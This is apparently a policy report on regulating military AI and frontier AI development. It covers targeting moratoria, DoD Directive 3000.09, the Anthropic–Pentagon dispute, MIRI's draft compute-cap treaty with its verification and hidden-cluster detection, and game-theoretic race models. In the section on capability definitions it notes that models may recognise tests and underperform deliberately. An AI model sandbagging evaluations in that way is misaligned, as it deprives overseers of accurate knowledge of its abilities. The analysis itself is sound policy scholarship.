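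The gap partly reflects the history of the negotiations. According to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026), international talks on military AI were until recently largely confined to autonomous weapons, a narrow subset of the military uses of AI. Recent reports from Gaza and Iran have drawn more attention to decision support.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI tools before anyone has tested them properly. Officers may also trust a machine's answer too readily (automation bias) and may be unable to tell when the data behind it are wrong.

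The faster software suggests targets, the less time people have to check each one. If it suggests 100 targets an hour, one officer reviewing them all has 36 seconds for each, while ten officers sharing the work would have six minutes. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The argument is strong because the army chooses both how fast the software runs and how many people check its suggestions.

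Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states had ensured that:

- the systems do not use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of people's rights
- people keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale they can mentally cope with
- decisions to use force are always deliberate and informed, and never automatic in practice
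- the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and armies are open about how they use them

Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, signed by 137 organisations, also asks companies to stop selling decision-support systems for military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Employees of Google and OpenAI were among the individual signatories. The signatories reject the idea that keeping a "human in the loop" is enough at present, because a person who has to approve targets very quickly may do so without properly checking them.

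The moratorium's wording would be hard to apply. If an officer studies the video before approving a target that AI suggested, the "basis" for the decision could be the AI's list or the officer's own judgement. A narrow reading would let armies continue most of what they do now, while a broad one might forbid software that only sorts video. The joint statement's call to halt AI in "the conduct of military targeting" could also stop an officer from using a tool that warns of a school beside the target. Compliance would also be hard to check, because rivals can examine a captured drone but not the software at an enemy's headquarters.

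Governments are far from agreeing on any of this. According to Klare, participants at the UN meeting in June considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend. Joris and colleagues write that most of the large technology companies that supply armies did not take an active part. They want future rules to cover these companies, whose general-purpose models and cloud services increasingly support military systems. Participants generally agreed to keep talking and left the next step to the UN General Assembly.

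## The case for relying on existing law and national rules for military AI

Russia and the United States blocked a mandate for treaty talks in November 2026. Both have argued in Geneva that the law of armed conflict already limits autonomous weapons, and that each country can apply that law through its own reviews and military orders. India has called a treaty premature, and Israel would rather judge each weapon under existing law. All four have weapons programmes that a treaty could restrict, so they are hardly neutral, but some of their arguments are good.

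### What existing law already forbids

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether a soldier or a program picked the target. It already prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a particular military target, and it prohibits launching a drone into a valley without taking feasible steps to find out whether civilians are there. Opponents of a treaty conclude that it would either repeat duties armies already have or forbid attacks that are now lawful.

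Suppose every civilian left a stretch of the front line two years ago. An army has a drone that attacks anyone there who carries a rifle, and long testing shows that it recognises surrender as well as soldiers do. Using it might be legal today. The treaty the ICRC wants would ban it because it targets people. The army might then shell the trenches instead, which could kill more of the wounded and of those trying to surrender.

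Supporters of a treaty can answer that many commanders will claim to have such a drone or such an empty battlefield, though few will. Existing law mostly consists of standards, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, which officers apply to their own side's attacks. A flat ban would sometimes forbid a harmless attack, but it would leave officers less room for wishful thinking.

The two camps had to agree on wording in September 2026, when the Geneva experts finished their report. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes that weakened it. The final text dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. If American diplomats did object to the last four terms, they were resisting language close to the Pentagon's own. The Pentagon's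 AI principles include "traceable" and "reliable", and its weapons policy calls for technology that the relevant staff can explain and audit. The diplomats would then have been objecting less to the content than to a duty that other countries could enforce.

### Precision, speed and jamming

In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States listed ways autonomy could protect civilians. A bomb can disable itself if it finds no target, so nobody steps on it years later. Software can warn a commander that civilians are nearby, and a weapon that steers itself can hit a target with fewer shots. Russia has also argued that automation reduces accidental strikes on civilians. Evidence from recent wars is mixed, and these benefits depend on how armies use the technology.

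People make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Snipers and a machine-gun team reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts seemed to confirm it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

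But Ramos would not let a machine make the decision. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simple. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will enable software to tell which. The story therefore gives good support for software that advises soldiers but little for weapons that replace their judgement.

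Opponents have a stronger case on defensive weapons. The curve of the Earth may hide a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until it is about 27 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, the missile would reach the ship 30 seconds after that. If ten came together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have three seconds per missile. This is a decisive argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but the ICRC and Human Rights Watch do not propose such a ban.

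Jamming is a harder problem for the two-tier approach. If a radar-hunting drone had to disarm itself whenever it lost its radio link, an enemy could protect its radars with a jammer. Negotiators could let the drone finish its attack within strict limits on area and time, but then nobody could call it off if a civilian ship appeared.

### Rivals and changing definitions

Checking whether a drone waits for a person's approval is much harder than looking for a chemical weapons factory, since approval may depend on a software setting that an army can change overnight. Opponents worry that careful countries would keep the treaty while their enemies secretly broke it. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a related point about American rules in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He said any policy discussion has to include what adversaries are doing, because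 American forces will have to respond to it.

The argument that other countries would cheat on a ban is weaker when the ban is narrow and covers a weapon that careful armies barely want. An army might lose little by giving up drones that find and attack people in a crowded city, whereas a navy without automatic defences could lose its ships.

Diplomats also have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Just Security, a legal publication, says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" systems. Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date after six months. A treaty that its parties can amend only by consensus might stay out of date for decades.

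*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors, targets and weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. A treaty about drones could miss the most important part of the system. Negotiators could reduce this risk by regulating the use of force, as Human Rights Watch proposes, instead of describing machines.

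A government can certainly update its own rules faster than 128 countries can update theirs. It can also loosen them faster.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

The main tool in existing law is the weapons review, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 protocol that contains the core rules on attacks. A party to the protocol that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

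Government lawyers reviewing a radar-hunting drone would study the test results and ask what else gives off similar pulses. They might approve it for the open sea and forbid it near a civilian airport. Such a review is more flexible than a treaty that sets the same limits for every such drone. The United States, India and Israel have not joined the protocol, but American policy requires legal reviews anyway.

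The reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and Article 36 does not require it to publish their findings. Other countries therefore have to trust that the review took place and that the lawyers could reject the weapon. That is a lot of trust to ask of rivals, especially when the government asking for it rejects a treaty because it expects them to cheat.

Frequent software updates make legal reviews of weapons harder. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as well known that battlefield technology is outpacing the armed forces, and they look for ways to improve reviews. If engineers update a drone's software every two weeks and a review takes three months, the software will be about six versions past the one under review by the time the lawyers finish. Lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance, but someone would still have to notice when an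 update fell outside that range.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The latest published version appears to be *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to resolve ambiguities left over from 2012. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. It also distinguished judgement over the use of force from manual control of the weapon.

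In practice, the phrase gets most of its meaning from the duties that accompany it. Weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. None of these duties requires a person to approve each target, so a crew that sends a drone to search a valley for a rocket launcher can exercise its judgement before launch.

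Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

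Several kinds of weapon are exempt, as these examples show.

| System | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a tank that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Autonomous but exempt |
| Drone that searches a valley for a type of rocket launcher | Senior review, twice |
| The same drone set to attack anyone with a rifle | Senior review, twice, but no ban |
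| Headquarters software that only lists suspected launchers | Probably outside the directive, because it is not itself a weapon |

The exemption for defensive weapons covers only those that fire at objects. A gun that automatically shot people approaching a base would need the full review. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", a term the Department of Defense does not define. The separate duties to test a weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgement still apply. But those duties fall largely on the armed services that want the weapon, so a waiver removes the most independent check.

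Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive does not require a human in the loop or ban autonomous weapons.

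### The pressure on the Pentagon's rules

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the senior review is because they know of so few cases. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created the review, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it. The first explanation is innocent, and the prospect of a review may even have discouraged reckless proposals. But other governments have little reason to rely on a review that isn't publicly known to have stopped any weapon.

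President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive on 5 June 2026 in NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the memorandum reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, gave the Pentagon 90 days for the update and called for a review every year. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

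A revision could tighten the rules or only update the definitions, but Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared it might loosen the rules. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons because soldiers don't want weapons that fail.

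That incentive is real, but it protects soldiers better than civilians. A drone that reliably destroys trucks is useful to an army even if some of the trucks carry families. Checking for such errors takes independent testers, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

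Meanwhile, the department is in a hurry to buy. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a plan to have it operating by October 2027 and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating such a command requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress did not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

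The Pentagon writes the directive, grants the waivers and wants the weapons, so the safeguards depend heavily on who runs the department. None of this proves that it will weaken them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic tried to add its own limits by refusing to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

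Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei said that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, and the dispute was about what it might do later.

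The Pentagon called Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. But the existing policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not impose the same restriction. It allows such weapons once senior officials approve them, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out Claude's use in them.

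The stronger reply is that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, insisted in a statement that appeared in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander does not want to discover during a war that a supplier reads the contract differently. Anthropic could answer that any company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

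The government did more than find another supplier. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Washington normally applies to firms from hostile countries. It restricts the military's use of Claude and also its use by defence contractors on Pentagon work. The department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results:

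- **San Francisco.** A judge blocked the government's measures on 27 March while the case went on. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. Lin found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Fortune (2026) quoted Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".
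- **Washington.** In April the federal appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges later seemed critical of the government at a hearing, but on 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in military systems as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

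The appeals court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge. Even after Lin's decision, a senior Pentagon official had insisted the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The judges were deciding how far the government could go in punishing or excluding a supplier, so neither ruling settles whether the military should use AI in autonomous weapons. The outcome is still discouraging for companies, because one that insists on limits can lose far more than the contract, and a competitor will probably take its place. NSPM-11 goes further and directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

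### Turning policy into statute

If neither a company nor the Pentagon should decide alone, Congress is the obvious alternative. The Senate Armed Services Committee took a step in that direction on 10 June 2026, when it finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Most of the draft's wording on AI came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted that wording.

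The draft would write the directive's review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, it would also make the phrase more specific by requiring that human operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, which would help investigators after an unlawful strike. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

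The clearest prohibition would bar anyone from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had also proposed banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left that out. The bill's protections against domestic surveillance, the other use that Anthropic refused, are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

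A statute would have one large advantage over the directive, because a president could not rewrite it by memorandum. It is less certain how much it would restrain the military. NOTUS pointed out that the draft still does not specify what human judgement should involve in planning an attack, so an officer who approved targets every few seconds might comply. The draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Like the directive, it would regulate drones that hunt people but would not ban them.

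The full Senate had not yet taken up the draft when NOTUS reported on it. Horowitz trusts the Pentagon to update its own directive sensibly, but he still wanted legislation. He thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that a human makes the decision to use force.

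## Whether limits on AI development can be defined and verified

A regulator can enforce a ban or a speed limit on AI development only if it can tell which systems the rule covers and find out who is building them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, is an unusually detailed plan for doing both. Its fifteen articles would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses.

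Milder laws would need much of the same monitoring. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a government has to monitor how AI chips are used whether it wants to slow AI development or halt it. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could watch a known company, but they couldn't find a company or foreign government training models in secret.

### What the draft agreement would cap

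The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

To get approval, a developer would have to report the run in advance and let officials examine all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. That is a lot to ask of a company with trade secrets, and the drafters accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

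The cap of 10²⁴ is very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computation to train, and GPT-4 about twenty times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose prohibitions start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Counting operations is fairly easy, but the thousandfold spread shows how much the choice of cap depends on judgement about the risk.

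### Calculating the size of a run

Inspectors can estimate the size of a run from the hardware:

computation = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The draft measures clusters in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

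Sixteen of these chips at 40% utilisation perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. They would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. At the same utilisation, 100,000 such chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

Countries would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, and an unregistered cluster would take years to exceed the compute cap. The drafters estimate two years, assuming 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic that runs about twice as fast, but someone trying to evade the cap might well wait that long.

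The draft provides for continuous monitoring because of the seven-hour figure. A large data centre could serve customers all day and break the cap overnight, so weekly inspections would not reliably catch a violation.

### Computation, capability or intended use

A law could also define forbidden systems by what they can do or by what their developers want them for. Either definition would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

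| Definition | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | A huge model that can only drive cars | A small but dangerous model trained with a much better method |
| Capability in tests | A model that has memorised virology exams but would be no help in a laboratory | A model that recognises the test and performs worse than it could |
| Intended use | A modest chatbot that its maker advertises as a step towards superintelligence | A powerful general-purpose model that its developer registers as a medical tool |

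Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, since that is what makes a system dangerous. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late. Tests also show that a model has an ability much more easily than they show that it lacks one, because a failed test may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right way to ask. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The competing definitions in the Sanders–Casar bill also require deciding which humans to compare a model with.

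Intended use is the easiest definition to cheat on, because the developer supplies the evidence and can change its mind after getting approval.

The draft uses all three definitions. It defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it uses computation to decide which training runs are illegal. If a developer breaks the training limits without permission, the draft presumes that it was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. The Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10²⁴ operations. These exceptions would prevent many false positives, but they would also give developers a reason to call a general-purpose model medical. Inspectors would have to check the training data and code instead of relying on the label.

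Computation is still the best of the three for deciding when a rule applies, because developers know it in advance. But a cap on it can become outdated, which is a serious problem for a treaty meant to last decades.

### Registering chips and checking their use

The draft gives each country 120 days to find all its clusters above the 16-chip limit, declare them and move them into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips, but would still own them and could use them remotely. A register would list each cluster's location and its chips' type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

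The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. The same document contains a more detailed timetable that allows two years to register the smallest clusters.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this would work today. China's growing chip industry could make tracking harder, especially if China stayed outside the agreement.

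Inspectors would then have to tell whether a registered cluster was training a new model or running an existing one. With current methods, chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model exchange much less. Slow cables between groups of chips can therefore prevent large-scale training while letting a company serve its customers. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the jobs a company declared to see whether the results matched.

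If they still couldn't be confident, the company would have to switch the chips off. This fallback is reliable, but it also stops the harmless work. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think it needs another two to five years of development.

### Hidden clusters

All of this covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as clusters get smaller, the search for hidden ones is the first part of verification to fail. The table lists their findings and how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation.

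| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Mostly detectable, because satellites can see the large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Hard, because its cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 9½ months | Very hard, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the cap in a month and look ordinary in satellite images. The estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government were hiding it, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

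There are enough hard-to-trace chips to supply a secret AI project. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The drafters propose detecting secret projects by combining satellite monitoring with sales records, electricity data, informants and interviews with the people who build and cool data centres. A secret project would have to avoid detection by all of these at once. Whistleblowers could report it anonymously and claim asylum abroad with their families.

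The low cap also provides a safety margin. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed 10²⁴ operations in a month, but it would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶, which the largest runs have already passed. With today's methods, such a cluster could break the agreement and still be far from producing superintelligence. The margin would shrink if a violator could combine many clusters or find a better training method.

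### Training across many sites

The 16-chip limit is based on the assumption that each small cluster operates alone. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a determined developer could exceed the cap by linking many clusters, each below the registration limit. The exact cost is uncertain because the calculation extrapolates well beyond the size of any published experiment, but the general result is fairly robust.

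Proponents reply that the draft now also requires registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, which makes this kind of training more expensive and forces violators to use more sites. They add that a register of individual chips would make it harder to collect enough of them, and that more sites mean more staff who might disclose the training. Inspectors who found one site on short notice might also find evidence that led them to others. The draft would also prohibit research that makes training across scattered sites easier.

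Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, which can keep their staff from reaching foreign investigators. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling. A similar scheme could cover illegal AI training.

Rahman, Barnett and Scher all work at MIRI, which wants an agreement of this kind, so their findings about the agreement's weaknesses are more persuasive than their confidence that the remedies would work.

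### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. According to Barnett, estimates of the yearly reduction in training computation range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

If the cap stays at 10²⁴ operations and training efficiency triples every year, a legal training run three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. That is more computation than GPT-4 took, and each operation achieves more with today's methods than with those of 2023. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, the cap would allow a model that capable in about ten months.

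The Technical Body could lower the cap to keep up, but it would also have to lower the registration limit. At the slower rate, the limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, so regulators would soon have to search for equipment small enough to fit under a desk. Barnett accepts that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers even if it became feasible.

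Progress is also less even than a yearly average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The cap could work for several years and then become far too loose after one discovery. The agreement tries to allow for this by letting the head of the Technical Body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

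The same research found that the gains from better methods are much smaller for small training runs. One earlier estimate put the improvement over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it may have been only about 20-fold. This helps the drafters somewhat, because a cheat with a few chips would miss some of the benefit of a better method.

### Verifying a ban on research

To slow this erosion, the draft would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a cap last.

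Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether others were obeying such a ban. For organisations that inspectors already know about, they include:

- full-time auditors in AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants
- AI programs that read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect most of its secrets
- monitoring software on researchers' work devices
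- reviews of training code on registered clusters, to spot unfamiliar methods that may have come from secret research

Governments would look for secret projects by interviewing researchers, searching buildings and computers under international warrants, gathering intelligence and rewarding whistleblowers. Scher also considers lie detectors, but scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening people.

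Interviews are practical only because few people can do this work, probably tens of thousands at most. If one of the best known of them suddenly disappeared from public life, other countries might notice. Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

The experiments are much harder to detect than the people who run them. About half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. This weakness is serious but not fatal. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test which ideas work at scale.

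AI that can do research would make the ban much harder to verify. A government with a secret data centre would no longer need to recruit well-known scientists, and inspectors can't interview a copied model they don't know about. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up work at Anthropic makes this problem more urgent than when MIRI published the draft in November 2025.

Even a fairly successful ban would probably only slow progress. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that training efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the agreement. At that rate, the cap would effectively loosen 27-fold in about eight years instead of three. The five extra years could be very valuable, but a cap meant to last for decades would still have to come down repeatedly.

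A government could also use the ban's interviews, searches and monitoring software against people who had done nothing wrong, such as political opponents or researchers in unrelated fields. Scher acknowledges this danger and says some of the measures would need extremely careful safeguards.

### Gains made after training

A model can improve a great deal after its main training run. The developer can train it further on a narrower task, which changes its parameters, or leave the parameters alone and give it better instructions, more tools or more time to reason.

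The draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the main cap, and anyone could download many of them, so the draft limits changes to these models instead of recalling them. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could carry out 10²³ operations in about three days.

Training caps don't cover better instructions or longer reasoning, because neither changes the model's parameters. Proponents answer that the Technical Body would keep testing models and could tighten the rules if old models became more capable. Barnett adds that a model that became dangerous only with a huge amount of reasoning would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

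That reply is weaker if the model is already dangerous with a modest amount of reasoning. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. Governments would have to monitor even small clusters and check what people were asking the models to do. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody could prove that no copies remained.

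The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, it was not clear that these could contribute much to building superintelligence. It is harder now to be confident that they can't. If current models can substantially speed up AI research, the agreement would have to restrict how people use them as well as how companies train new ones. The drafters expected monitoring people's use of models to be more invasive and weren't sure how well it would work.

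### Responding to violations

Under the draft, a country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order a short-notice inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Any one country could face at most 20 such inspections a year.

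If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The same would apply to countries outside the agreement. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

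The weakest part of this procedure is the decision to inspect. The Council acts by consensus and would begin with only two members, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, gives members no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no member has ever requested one. A refusal would look suspicious but wouldn't prove that the country was hiding anything. The other country would have to rely on its own intelligence to decide whether to impose sanctions or attack.

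## Whether rival states and companies would keep to limits

Inspections help only if the parties want an agreement to last, and many opponents of limits think no sensible rival would keep one. They argue that if one side stops, the other gains by carrying on, so both will carry on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps identify when they are right.

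### Two versions of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country either develops it carefully or speeds up and accepts less safety. The winner gets a large prize and the loser a smaller one. If either speeds up, both face the extra danger.

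Suppose winning is worth 10 points, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a fast one. With a shared loss of 1 point, the average scores are as follows, with A's first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The choice between racing and holding back is a prisoner's dilemma for two rivals, A and B. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both get 5 when they would have got 6 if both had held back.

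If the shared cost is 4 points, the results change.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

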